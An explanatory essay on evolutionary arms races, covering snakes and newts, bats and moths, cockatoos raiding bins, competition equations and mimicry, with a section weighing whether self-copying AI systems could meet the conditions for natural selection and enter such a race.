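# Evolutionary arms races between different kinds of intelligence, and whether AI systems could enter them

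## What an evolutionary arms race is and what it needs

The common garter snake of western North America eats newts whose skin holds one of the most potent nerve poisons known. The two animals are in an evolutionary arms race, in which the newts have become more poisonous over many generations and the snakes more resistant. Biologists have described similar races between hosts and parasites, and between plants and the insects that eat them. Some writers now ask whether AI systems could enter such a race, against people or against one another. The idea is older than computers. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, recounts that in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler speculated that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world".

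The newts' poison, tetrodotoxin, blocks the channels through which sodium enters nerve and muscle cells, which stops the signals that make muscles move. Some newts carry up to 14 milligrams of it, enough to kill ten to twenty people (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008, *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*). Resistant snakes have sodium channels with a different structure in their muscles, and some populations withstand 10 to 1,000 times as much poison as other kinds of garter snake. The resistance is heritable, but it makes the snakes move less well. Where the newts are absent or harmless, the snakes lack this resistance.

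The biologists Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, set out the general pattern in 1979. An adaptation in one lineage, say the prey, changes which predators do best. The predators' counter-adaptation changes which prey do best, and if this continues in both directions the two sides can escalate. An evolutionary arms race, then, is a series of inherited changes in two lineages, where selection favoured each change because of changes in the other lineage. (A lineage is a population together with its ancestors and descendants.)

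Even the newts and snakes only partly meet that definition on current evidence. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, sampled 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine places in Washington and Oregon. The snakes' resistance matched the local newts' toxicity more closely than relatedness among the snake populations could explain, which is a clear sign of adaptation. But relatedness among the newt populations predicted the newts' toxicity noticeably better than the snakes' resistance or the local environment did. The newts' ancestors had also evolved milder toxicity about 30 million years ago, before the arms race began, according to *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts*. So the snakes have clearly adapted to the newts. The newts have probably adapted to the snakes too, at least where the newts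 are extremely toxic and the snakes extremely resistant, but this is harder to show.

The phrase "AI arms race" usually refers to a commercial race, not an evolutionary one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that companies and nations compete to build more capable AI. Engineers improve their systems by studying a rival's product and planning a better one, and a firm that falls behind can buy or imitate the winner's design, so no lineage has to inherit anything. A commercial race may still influence an evolutionary one by affecting which AI systems people keep and copy, but either could happen without the other.

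### Natural selection and its three conditions

The changes in an arms race spread by natural selection. *The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the usual statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals in a population must differ (variation). Those differences must go with differences in how well the individuals survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). A population that meets all three conditions will evolve.

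Suppose, for example, that a population contains 100 individuals of variant A and 100 of variant B. Each A leaves 2.0 offspring on average and each B leaves 2.2. Offspring are of the same variant as their parent, and the parents then die. The ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 2.2/2.0, or 1.1, every generation, and so by 1.1 to the tenth power, about 2.59, over ten generations. There are then 102,400 As and about 265,600 Bs, so B's share has risen from 50 to 72 percent. After fifty generations it is above 99 percent. But a new variant usually starts out rare, and the same advantage then takes much longer to make it common. If B starts at 1 percent, it reaches only 2.6 percent after ten generations and takes 49 generations to pass 50 percent.

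None of this happens without heredity. If the offspring of both variants were A or B at random, each generation would start at about 50 percent B, however many offspring the Bs left.

The numbers 2.0 and 2.2 are the fitnesses of the two variants, assuming that all the offspring live to breed. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that themselves reproduce. It is not a measure of strength or cleverness, and it depends on the surroundings. Lewontin describes an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. Copying mistakes produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage. Biologists call the resources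 and conditions that a population lives on its niche, and a change of niche can make an advantageous trait useless or harmful.

Nothing in that test tube was alive. Lewontin stressed that his conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. So it is reasonable to ask whether software meets them.

He also pointed out that natural selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria divide at different rates in more broth than they can use, selection still occurs, because the faster strain makes up an ever larger share of the population. But the strains are not in an arms race, because neither one's growth depends on the other's traits, so a change in one gives the other nothing to adapt to. An arms race needs coevolution, in which each of two lineages exerts selection on the other.

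Coevolution can stop even while the two sides keep meeting. Hanifin and his colleagues compared newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They found no place where the newts were too poisonous for the local snakes, but at ten the snakes were so resistant that they could eat any local newt without slowing down. A somewhat more poisonous newt would still be eaten there, and a somewhat more resistant snake would gain nothing, so neither trait is under selection from the other side. A race therefore continues only if the outcome of an encounter depends on the traits of both sides.

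### The Red Queen

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published fossil evidence that the lineages in a group die out at a roughly constant rate, no matter how long they have existed. If half of them vanish in ten million years (a made-up figure), half of the rest vanish in the next ten million. This is odd if adaptation makes a lineage better at surviving. Van Valen proposed that much of what a species must adapt to is other species, which are adapting as well. Evolution among competing species therefore never stops, because each lineage must keep adapting just to keep its chances of survival from falling. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

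The hypothesis is easy to overstate. It does not predict progress. Species go on evolving, but their average fitness relative to one another stays the same, as Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, explain. It does not deny that climate and geology matter either; Van Valen's point was that evolution would continue even if they stood still. Nor does it say that every pair of enemies must escalate. Brockhurst and his colleagues describe three patterns:

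- In escalation, both sides push a trait in one direction, like the newts' poison and the snakes' resistance.
- In a chase, the victim evolves away from its exploiter, which follows. Crossbills' beaks and the pine cones they feed on seem to work like this.
- In fluctuation, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common. Rare types then do better and become common, and the parasites adapt to those.

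Escalation can also end when the two sides reach a balance or one goes extinct. Or the traits may hinder survival or reproduction so much that both sides evolve less extreme versions of them.

Other biologists think the hypothesis claims too much even when stated carefully. The constant rate of extinction is in dispute. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, reject the assumptions that adaptation is continuous, that organisms are important causes of one another's extinction, and that species divide a fixed stock of resources. In their simple model of three species, all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. The ten places where snakes have out-evolved the newts fit this criticism well, since the race there has stopped, at least for now. It seems safe to claim only that, while two lineages exert selection on each other, the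 one that stops adapting tends to fall behind.

### Intelligence in the plural

The newts and snakes compete through a poison and a protein, but in other races the weapons are senses and brains. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the question of which side is more intelligent often has no good answer. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and an animal or machine can be excellent with some and hopeless with others. Bats interpret sonar better than people do but cannot follow a legal argument, and people cannot sense electric fields in water. Ranking them all on one scale would require listing the tasks, deciding how much each one counts, and adding up the scores. Another list with other weightings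 would be about as reasonable and could give a very different ranking.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call humanlike minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". The terms describe how similar a mind is to ours, not how good it is. A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. Their main example is image-recognition programs, which can completely mislabel a picture after researchers alter it in ways that no person would notice. Later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People are also fooled by optical illusions, and nobody treats those as proof that humans lack intelligence.

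General-purpose AI has shown the same unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described systems that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Particular gaps like this may close quickly, but the argument against a single scale does not depend on any one of them. However, even if no overall ranking exists, one party can still be better at everything that matters in a particular contest, and then it will probably win.

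In *Remarks on AI from NZ*, the novelist Neal Stephenson compares animal minds on three axes that describe their relation to people. The first is how much people matter to the animal. Dragonflies probably do not know that people exist, ravens recognise individual humans but live without them, and a lapdog would soon die in the wild. The second is how well the animal understands human minds. Dogs read people well, while wolves, whose DNA is almost identical, see them as dangerous prey. The third is how much harm the animal can do, deliberately like a bear, by accident like a horse that crushes someone against a wall, or in a swarm.

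Stephenson then compares chatbots to lapdogs, because they are attuned to people and exist to please them. He expects more from AIs like sheepdogs, which do useful work that people cannot do themselves, and he thinks there will also be AIs like ravens and dragonflies. He hopes that competition will keep any one kind from taking over, as he believes it does in nature. The analogy comes from a ten-minute talk and proves nothing about AI, but its axes are useful for thinking about arms races because they describe relations between two parties. An animal that lives by reading people is under evolutionary pressure to get better at it, while a dragonfly that never notices people can hardly evolve in response to their thoughts.

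### What an AI system would need

In a comment under Stephenson's text, a reader who works in AI objected that present systems are "mounds of lifeless floating point numbers" and that it is unclear how they would come to respond to evolutionary pressure. The quoted phrase is a fair description of what is stored on disk. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write, answer questions and produce computer code. What it has learned is stored in a file as numbers called weights. A model is called open-weight when its developer publishes that file. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that others can then run and modify the model. The developer cannot take it back once it is published. A model on its own only turns input into output. An agent is a model together with the software, instructions and tools that let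 it act over many steps, for instance by running programs or sending messages. Two agents may share the same weights and still behave differently because their instructions differ.

Whether such a system could enter an arms race depends first on copying. Anyone with enough storage can duplicate a weights file, but to reproduce on its own, an AI system would have to bring about the duplication itself and obtain the processors and electricity the copy needs to run.

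The copies must also differ, and pass their differences on. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so heredity is excellent but there is hardly any variation. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because some spread more than others, but they do not mutate. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) says that heritable variation is also "not naturally present" in modern AI systems. Researchers can add it, however. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes language models that copy themselves with heritable variation, and so meet two of the three conditions. To look for the third, selection, the researchers let a deliberately poor copier evolve in a population. Mutation may not be necessary, since a system could pass on what it has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution,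 in which offspring inherit characteristics that a parent acquired during its life.

An arms race also needs selection, which means that differences between copies affect how many further copies each one leaves. It matters a great deal whether people choose which copies multiply, as a dog breeder does, or nobody does. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether today's AI development counts as natural selection in any interesting sense.

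A population of AI systems might meet all three conditions and still evolve without affecting any other lineage, like the bacteria in surplus broth. For an arms race, it would have to compete with another lineage for something, such as computing power, electricity, money or human attention, so that each side's success depended on the other's traits. If the other lineage were humanity, human genes would change far too slowly to keep up with software that can change in days. People would have to respond mostly through what they inherit culturally, such as habits, skills and laws, and Lewontin's conditions allow for this kind of inheritance.

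## Competition between animals with different senses and brains

Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races as between species or within one, and as symmetric or asymmetric. In a symmetric race both sides get better at the same thing, as when two kinds of tree grow taller to reach the light. In an asymmetric race they get better at different things, such as catching and escaping. The newts and snakes are in an asymmetric race, and so are cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks. Most races between animals with very different senses and brains are also asymmetric, because one side usually lives by eating or exploiting the other.

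### The life-dinner principle

A fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only its dinner and can try again, but a rabbit that fails to escape loses its life and will have no more offspring. Dawkins and Krebs concluded that, other things being equal, selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits than on foxes, so rabbits should tend to stay ahead. They called this the life-dinner principle, and biologists still use it to explain why so many attacks by predators fail.

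Other things are often not equal, since a snake that bites a poisonous newt risks its own life. Some biologists have argued that predators hardly coevolve with their prey unless the prey are dangerous. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, review several such objections and add a more basic one. The life-dinner principle describes a single chase, but selection also depends on how often each animal is in a chase. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so a fox hunts constantly while a given rabbit may rarely meet a fox. Dawkins himself made this point in 1982 and called it the rare-enemy principle, but nobody had worked out whether its effect is stronger than that of the life-dinner principle.

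In the first of their two models, prey die either because a predator catches them or from other causes, and predators die either because they catch too little or from other causes. Let p be the proportion of attacks that succeed. The strength of selection on each side is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p in that side's favour. Their equations for it simplify to

strength of selection = (share of that side's deaths due to failure in the contest) / p

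Since p is the same for both, selection is stronger on the species for which the contest causes a larger share of deaths. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each fox catches 50 rabbits a year and there are 100 rabbits per fox. Foxes then kill rabbits at a rate of 0.5 per rabbit per year. If other causes kill rabbits at a rate of 1.5, foxes cause a quarter of rabbit deaths. If hunger causes half of fox deaths, selection is twice as strong on the foxes, even though missing one meal does a fox little harm. With only 20 rabbits per fox and the other numbers unchanged, foxes would cause 62.5 percent of rabbit deaths, and selection would be stronger on the rabbits.

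The second model tracks how running speed evolves in both species, assuming that the faster animal wins each chase. Selection on both species is strongest when their speeds are similar and weakens once one is far ahead, as has happened where the snakes can eat any local newt. In many cases, both species keep getting faster while the gap between them settles at a constant size. The predators end up ahead when prey are common enough relative to predators.

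The models assume that population sizes are fixed and that speed has no drawbacks, so their exact results should not be taken too seriously. But McLean and colleagues also cite studies of food webs in which the traits animals use to get food typically evolve much faster than the traits that protect them from being eaten. The life-dinner principle, taken as a general rule, would predict the opposite. It probably describes a real effect, but one that differences in population size can easily outweigh.

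### Bats and moths

A bat hunting at night sends out pulses of ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear, and judges the distance to an object from the time between the pulse and its echo. This works in complete darkness, but the calls can reveal the bat to its prey. A moth hears the call on its way out, while the bat must wait for a much fainter echo. Moths with ears can hear bats up to 100 metres away, according to Bullington, Seidensticker and colleagues (2021), in *Do the evolutionary interactions between moths and bats promote niche partitioning*. A bat typically detects a moth only within several metres. Ears that pick up ultrasound evolved in moths at least six separate times.

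These ears are extremely simple. In the large group that includes the noctuid moths, each ear has two sensory cells that respond to sound, one about 20 decibels less sensitive than the other, as *Adaptive auditory risk assessment in the dogbane tiger moth* describes. A faint call excites only the more sensitive cell, while a loud call excites both. Bats also call faster as they close in, and noctuid moths seem to judge the danger from both loudness and call rate. According to *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth*, moths with ears generally turn away from faint, infrequent pulses, and zigzag, loop or drop to the ground when the pulses are loud and rapid.

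Evasive flight raises a moth's chance of survival by 40 to 50 percent over that of earless species in the same area, according to studies cited in *The anti-bat strategy of ultrasound absorption*. Having more sensory cells for detecting bats does not seem to help much. Some moths have one such cell per ear and others have up to four, but *Discrepancies in the spiking threshold and frequency sensitivity of nocturnal moths* reports no significant difference between them in behaviour or escape rate.

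A moth with only one or two hearing cells in each ear can evade a bat, whose nervous system is far more capable overall, because the moth's problem is much narrower. The bat has to find a small object in the dark, tell it from a leaf, locate it to within a few centimetres and reach it while it moves. The moth only has to detect that a bat is near and get out of its way. It needs no picture of the bat and no plan, and an erratic flight path may even be better than a planned one because it is harder to predict.

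Many tiger moths click to warn bats that they are distasteful, but Grote's tiger moth, *Bertholdia trigona*, is edible to most bats, and its clicks jam their sonar. The clicks are so frequent that some reach the bat just before the moth's echo does, which disrupts the bat's estimate of distance. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* explains that the bat may then go through its whole capture sequence in the wrong place. Bats soon get used to a startling noise, but in laboratory trials they were no better at catching clicking moths after a week than on the first night, so the clicks do more than startle them.

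Corcoran and Conner (2012) measured this effect in the wild in *Sonar jamming in the field*. They removed the sound-producing organs of some of these moths, then used infrared cameras to film bats attacking both silenced and clicking moths. The bats caught more than ten times as many silenced moths as clicking ones. Diving towards the ground also reduced captures, whether or not the moth could click. Moths that clicked and dived at the same time "got away every time", Corcoran told Discover (*Moths Wait until Bats Lock On, Then Jam Their Sonar*).

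Fernández, Dowdy and Conner (2022), in *High duty cycle moth sounds jam bat echolocation*, tested how much clicking it takes to jam a bat's echolocation. They hung deafened wax moths, which do not click, on threads in a flight cage and played recorded clicks from a loudspeaker while three big brown bats attacked. The clicks filled between 0 and 46 percent of the time. In silence the bats caught 77 percent of the moths. Each extra percentage point of clicking lowered the odds of a capture by about 4 percent, which works out to roughly one capture in three attempts at the highest level. There was no threshold at which jamming began. A click interferes with an echo only if it arrives in the two milliseconds or so before it, so more clicks make it more likely that one will.

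The same bats seemed to compensate partly for the clicking by lengthening the buzz of very rapid calls that ends an attack. They caught more moths when the buzz lasted longer, and in failed attacks the buzz tended to be longer when there was more clicking. Because this change happened within the bats' lifetimes and only three bats were studied, it is not strong evidence of an evolved response.

Quiet calling by bats is better evidence of an arms race. The barbastelle, a European bat, feeds mainly on moths with ears, and its calls have 10 to 100 times lower amplitude than those of other bats that hunt in the same way. *An aerial-hawking bat uses stealth echolocation to counter moth hearing* (2010) established this by combining recordings from moths' nerves with DNA from the bats' droppings. Barbastelles also call more and more softly as they approach, according to the Max Planck Institute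 for Biological Intelligence's *How barbastelle bats trick moths* (2018). The moth's simple ear cannot distinguish a quiet bat nearby from a loud one far away by loudness alone, so a moth that takes a faint call to mean a distant bat will react too late. However, calling quietly also means that the bat can detect prey only at short range.

The North American bat *Corynorhinus townsendii* also calls quietly when it hunts. In *Predator counteradaptations*, Corcoran and Conner (2017) compared it in a flight cage with a species that calls at normal volume. Moths were 49 to 66 percent less likely to dodge or to jam its sonar when the quiet bat attacked. Its capture success was 31 percent higher against moths overall and 52 percent higher against Grote's tiger moth. They concluded that quiet calling evolved to counter the moths' defences, because it shortens the bat's detection range and has no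 known benefit outside hunting.

That meets the stricter of two standards in Ratcliffe (2016), in *Evolutionary Escalation*. A bat trait has weak support as a counter-adaptation if it lets bats eat more eared prey than expected from the local supply, and strong support if nothing else plausibly explains the trait. Still, the two bat species differ in more than the volume of their calls, so the comparison doesn't show that quiet calls account for the whole difference in captures. It is easier to establish that moths evolved in response to bats. Hearing has degenerated in some moths that bats no longer hunt, as we would expect if moths had hearing because of bats.

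### Cockatoos and householders

People and sulphur-crested cockatoos in the suburbs of southern Sydney have been competing over rubbish bins only since the 2010s, whereas bats and moths have been adapting to each other for tens of millions of years. The cockatoos, large white parrots, prise up the lid with their beaks, walk along the rim and flip the lid open to reach bread and other leftovers. A 2021 study found that they learn this by watching one another, and that their technique differs from place to place. Residents cannot simply lock the lid, because it has to fall open when the rubbish truck tips the bin upside down.

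In 2022, behavioural ecologist Barbara Klump and her colleagues studied how residents protect their bins from cockatoos. They inspected 3,283 bins in four suburbs and surveyed 1,134 people from 401 suburbs, as Audubon's *Wild Cockatoos and Humans Compete for a Rubbish Prize* reports. Of the people surveyed, 172 protected their bins, and 64 percent of those had drawn on what others did when they chose a method. The team recorded more than 50 methods and ranked them by how much they altered the bin. A rubber snake on the lid got a 2, a heavy rock a 3 and a weight fixed to the lid a 5, according to Scientific American's *Cockatoos Work to Outsmart Humans in Escalating Garbage Bin Wars*. Bins close together tended to have similar protection, which fits the survey answers about learning from others.

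The defences also escalated. Residents most often changed their method because the birds had defeated the old one. Cockatoos learned to push bricks off the lid, so people turned to sticks or old shoes wedged through the hinges, or to fixed weights and special locks. Science News reports that the team saw no birds get into bins with these stronger defences. But one of the researchers writes in The Conversation's *An arms race over food waste* that sticks and ropes have had only varying success. Weights under the lid work best, because a cockatoo can't lift the weighted lid but a truck can still open it.

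Klump and her colleagues call this a possible "innovation arms race", in which each side's new behaviour spreads by learning and prompts a new behaviour on the other side. The human half is well supported. For the birds, they showed that opening an unprotected bin spreads from bird to bird, but not that pushing off bricks does. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who studies tool use in cockatoos and was not involved, told Audubon he would bet that each bird works out such solutions for itself. If he is right, cockatoos pass on only the first step, opening an unprotected bin. Lucy Aplin, the study's senior author, accepts that the evidence for a race is still indirect. Cockatoos do spread other skills. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* reports that a population in western Sydney has learned to work the twist handles of drinking fountains, and that 46 percent of the marked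 birds managed it during 44 days of observation at one fountain. But nobody seems to have seen cockatoos do this anywhere else, although such fountains are common.

Cultural change is fast because it does not depend on births and deaths. A moth with a better ear can pass it on only to its own offspring, and even a clearly advantageous gene can take dozens of generations to become common if it starts out rare. A person who thinks of a better lock can show it to the whole street in a week, and the neighbours can switch to it the same day. People can also design a new method to solve a particular problem, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help.

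Each generation has to relearn a cultural skill. Moths of an eared species hatch with working ears, but young cockatoos have to learn to open bins, and the skill would disappear if the birds stopped practising it for long enough. A cultural skill also spreads only where learners can watch someone who has it. Learning a trick does not improve the ability to learn. Klump told AFP (2022) that she doubted protecting bins would make cockatoos smarter. For that to happen, birds that failed at bins would have to leave fewer offspring, but bins are on the street only once a week, and the birds live mostly on seeds and plants. A defence that is beyond a cockatoo's strength or understanding could therefore work for a very long time.

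### Sharing or dividing a niche

Householders do not want the leftovers for themselves. Where two species do live on the same food, each can harm the other without ever meeting it. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations for this in the 1920s and 1930s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change. r is how fast a species grows when resources are plentiful. K, the carrying capacity, is the number at which it would level off without the other species. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more individual of species 1. It is 0 if species 2 has no effect on species 1, and 1 if the two effects are equal.

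To find out which species survives, suppose that one has filled the habitat and a few individuals of the other arrive. Let K₁ be 1,000, K₂ be 800 and both coefficients be 0.9. If species 1 is at 1,000, species 2 faces as much competition as it would from 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 of its own kind. The habitat can sustain only 800 of them, so species 2 dies out. If species 2 is at 800 instead, species 1 faces the equivalent of only 0.9 × 800 = 720 of its own kind. This is below 1,000, so species 1 increases and replaces species 2. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. The growth rates r affect how long it takes but not which species survives.

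Now let both coefficients be 0.5, with everything else unchanged. Species 2 arrives and feels the equivalent of 500, which is below 800, and species 1 in its turn would feel 400, which is below 1,000. Each can increase when it is rare, so both survive. The numbers settle at 800 of species 1 and 400 of species 2. Species 1 still has the higher carrying capacity, but it now limits itself more than it limits its rival. (If both coefficients are well above 1, whichever species is more common at the start usually wins.)

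Different senses can keep these coefficients low. Bullington and colleagues analysed insect DNA in the droppings of four species of bat and three species of night bird on the same land in Montana. The birds hunt by sight and the bats by sonar. Noctuid moths, which have ears, turned up in samples from 82 percent of common poorwills and 69 percent of flammulated owls, but from only 4 percent of big brown bats and no silver-haired bats. The bats more often ate earless moths such as the spruce budworm. Overlap in diet between any two species ranged from 2 to 22 percent. The moths' defences against sonar therefore seem to leave more of the eared moths to the birds, so that the arms race between bats and moths reduces competition between bats and birds.

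The pattern is not perfect, since 35 percent of long-legged myotis bats had eaten noctuids, compared with 32 percent of common nighthawks. A low overlap also doesn't prove that the species would harm each other if they ate the same things. That depends on whether food is scarce, and the equations assume that it is.

Different abilities reduce competition when they give each side access to something the other cannot easily use, but intensify it when they are different ways of getting the same scarce thing. A bat that calls quietly enough to catch eared moths takes food that louder bats leave for birds, so it competes with birds more than the louder bats do, even though it still hunts by sonar and the birds still hunt by sight. In the numerical example, species 2 can return from low numbers only while α₂₁ is below K₂/K₁, which is 0.8. If species 1 evolved a way to reach food that only species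 2 had been able to reach, α₂₁ would rise towards that limit. The extra food would probably also raise K₁, which would lower the limit.

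## Mimicry and deception

An animal can also live among animals with different senses by resembling something they avoid or want. Hoverflies cannot sting, but many have the yellow and black bands of a wasp, and birds that avoid wasps often avoid these hoverflies too. The hoverfly is the mimic, the wasp is the model, and the bird is the receiver, which reads the signal and acts on it.

Selection favours a closer resemblance only while some receiver can tell the mimic from its model in the time it has. A fly that differs from a wasp only in ways that no predator notices is as safe as a perfect copy, so further improvement brings it no more offspring. If predators get better at telling them apart, the fly has to match more of the wasp's features, and fly and predator may then be in an arms race.

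### How good a copy has to be

Living hoverflies show only the resemblances to wasps that have evolved. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested others in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They scanned real flies and wasps, computed insects that were 25, 50 or 75 percent wasp, and printed them in colour. They fixed the prints to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge, where wild great tits came to feed. Dishes with a fly on the lid held a mealworm, and those with a wasp were empty. After three weeks, 88 percent of the first 15 dishes the birds opened had a fly on them.

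The researchers then added the intermediate insects, all with mealworms. Within about ten days the birds were opening every kind of mimic sooner than the wasps, even the best mimics, which look more like a common wasp to the human eye than any living hoverfly does. The more wasp-like prints still had some protection, because the birds left them until later.

Other predators were easier to fool. Praying mantises treated a print that was half wasp much as they treated a full wasp, and crab spiders seemed to do the same. Jumping spiders, which have sharper eyes, did so only when the print was 75 percent wasp. The comparison with the birds is rough, since the researchers had to train these animals differently and tested only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders. Still, the results could explain why many hoverflies look like poor copies to us, since a fly whose main enemies are mantises would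 gain little from a better disguise. Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024) add in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry* that people usually look at hoverflies from above, whereas a predator may approach from the side or below.

Receivers also give some features more weight than others. In another of the printing experiments, domestic chicks responded mainly to colour and, to a lesser degree, size, while shape and pattern had weaker effects. The chicks eventually pecked at everything, but they typically took 1.28 seconds to attack a wasp and 0.86 seconds to attack a fly. The extra time could let a live insect escape.

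Szabó, Váňová and colleagues (2025), in *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, found that colour can protect a mimic even when its shape is inaccurate. They trained great tits to avoid photographs of ants, which had bitter bait underneath, and to accept photographs of ordinary spiders. Then they showed the birds spiders that mimic ants. Birds that had learned about black and reddish ants attacked one black and reddish spider less often than birds that had seen only black ants, even though the spider's shape is a rather poor match for an ant's.

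A bird may ignore a difference it can see. When Taylor and colleagues gave birds a larger set of wasp-like prints to sort out, the birds became less choosy over the first ten days, perhaps because telling the prints apart was no longer worth the effort. Whether it is worth the effort depends on the consequences of a mistake.

### When an attack pays

Suppose that a predator cannot tell toxic animals from harmless ones that look the same. Let q be the share of toxic animals among these lookalikes, b the gain from eating a harmless one, and c the cost of attacking a toxic one. The average result of an attack is

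(1 − q)b − qc

Leaving the animal alone gains nothing and costs nothing, so attacking pays only if this is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is

q < b/(b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 3, the threshold is 1/4, so the predator should attack when fewer than a quarter of the lookalikes are toxic and avoid them all when more are.

This is why mimicry protects less as mimics become more common. With 100 toxic animals and 100 mimics, q is 50 percent and an attack loses 1 on average. With 300 mimics, q falls to 25 percent and an attack breaks even. With 400, q falls to 20 percent and an attack gains 0.2, so predators should start eating both the mimics and the toxic animals. In general, mimics can outnumber their models by a ratio of up to c to b before the protection fails, so a more dangerous model can protect more mimics.

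The threshold also depends on what other food is available. If the predator could gain an amount a by spending the same time on other food, attacking pays only when q is below (b − a)/(b + c). With a at 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold drops from 25 to 20 percent, and mimics are safer. Hungry predators with few alternatives should take more risks.

Real predators have to estimate q from experience, and their estimates differ, so they do not switch at an exact percentage. But the direction of the effect is well supported. In their two-day test, Szabó and colleagues put edible bait under all the ant-mimicking spiders. After the birds had met these mimics, they attacked more of the ants as well. A mimic therefore harms its model, and models that look different from their mimics should do better. Mimics that keep up with the change should then do better too, which would be a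 chase rather than an escalation.

### Warning clicks

Biologists call a harmless species' resemblance to a harmful one Batesian mimicry, after the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described it in butterflies in the 1860s. It can work through any sense. A bat can learn to associate the warning clicks of toxic tiger moths with a bad taste. In *Acoustic Aposematism and Evasive Action*, Dowdy and Conner (2016) filmed wild bats attacking two such species. Moths able to click were less likely to be caught than moths they had silenced, by a factor of 1.8 in one species and 1.6 in the other.

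An edible moth that clicks could benefit from the same lesson. Barber and Conner (2007), in *Acoustic mimicry in a predator–prey interaction*, tested this with bats raised in captivity that had never met a clicking moth. Each night they offered every bat sixteen tethered moths, one at a time, twelve of which were silent and edible. For five nights the other four were *Cycnia tenera*, a toxic tiger moth that clicks, and the bats learned to avoid it. On the sixth night the researchers replaced it with *Euchaetes egle*, which clicks but is edible.

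Eight of the ten bats caught none of the edible clickers that night, and seven of those eight still avoided them four nights later. Some of the seven caught a few on the second night but mostly dropped them uneaten. When the researchers then removed the moths' sound organs, these seven caught and ate every moth.

The seven bats were making a mistake under the threshold rule, because none of the clicking moths were toxic any more. But a bat that refuses clicking moths, or drops them untasted, cannot find out that they have become edible. A warning can therefore keep protecting a mimic for some time after the model has disappeared.

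The other three bats, all red bats, a species that feeds mainly on moths, learned that the mimics were edible. By the seventh night, two were eating every mimic they caught, and by the tenth, the third was eating half of those offered. When the toxic species returned, the three bats left it alone with a single exception. *Naïve bats discriminate arctiid moth warning* points out that the two species' calls are not identical, and the bats could evidently hear a difference. Where such bats are common, selection should favor edible moths that sound more like toxic ones.

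Tiger beetles may also mimic the sounds of toxic moths. Seven species click when they hear a recorded bat attack. *Tiger beetles produce anti-bat ultrasound and are probable Batesian moth mimics* reports that the beetles' clicks fill only 1 to 3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent or more in moths that jam sonar. If the effect Fernández and colleagues measured also applies to beetles, so little clicking would lower the odds of capture by only about 4 to 12 percent. The beetles more plausibly benefit from sounding like toxic moths than from jamming sonar.

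### Toxic species with a shared signal

Toxic species often resemble one another as well. The German naturalist Fritz Müller explained in the 1870s how this can benefit each species. Young predators have to learn what to avoid, and they kill some prey in the process. Suppose the predators in an area kill 100 animals with a given warning signal before they have all learned to avoid it. A toxic species of 9,000 with its own signal then loses 1.1 percent of its members, and one of 1,000 loses 10 percent. If the two share a signal and predators attack them in proportion to their numbers, they lose 100 animals in total, or 1 percent of each species. The rare species benefits far more, so it is under stronger selection to copy the common one.

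Barber and Conner tested this too, with seven more bats. After five nights with one toxic species, the bats met a second one and avoided it almost completely on the first night, catching only one moth between them. When the researchers later silenced the second species, the bats caught the moths about as often as edible ones and then dropped them all, which showed that the clicks, not the smell or wingbeat, had been keeping the bats away.

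In this case the signal doesn't mislead the bat, which is right to avoid both species. Each toxic species that uses the signal also raises q, and each harmless one lowers it, so a signal shared by several toxic species can support more harmless mimics than any of those species could alone.

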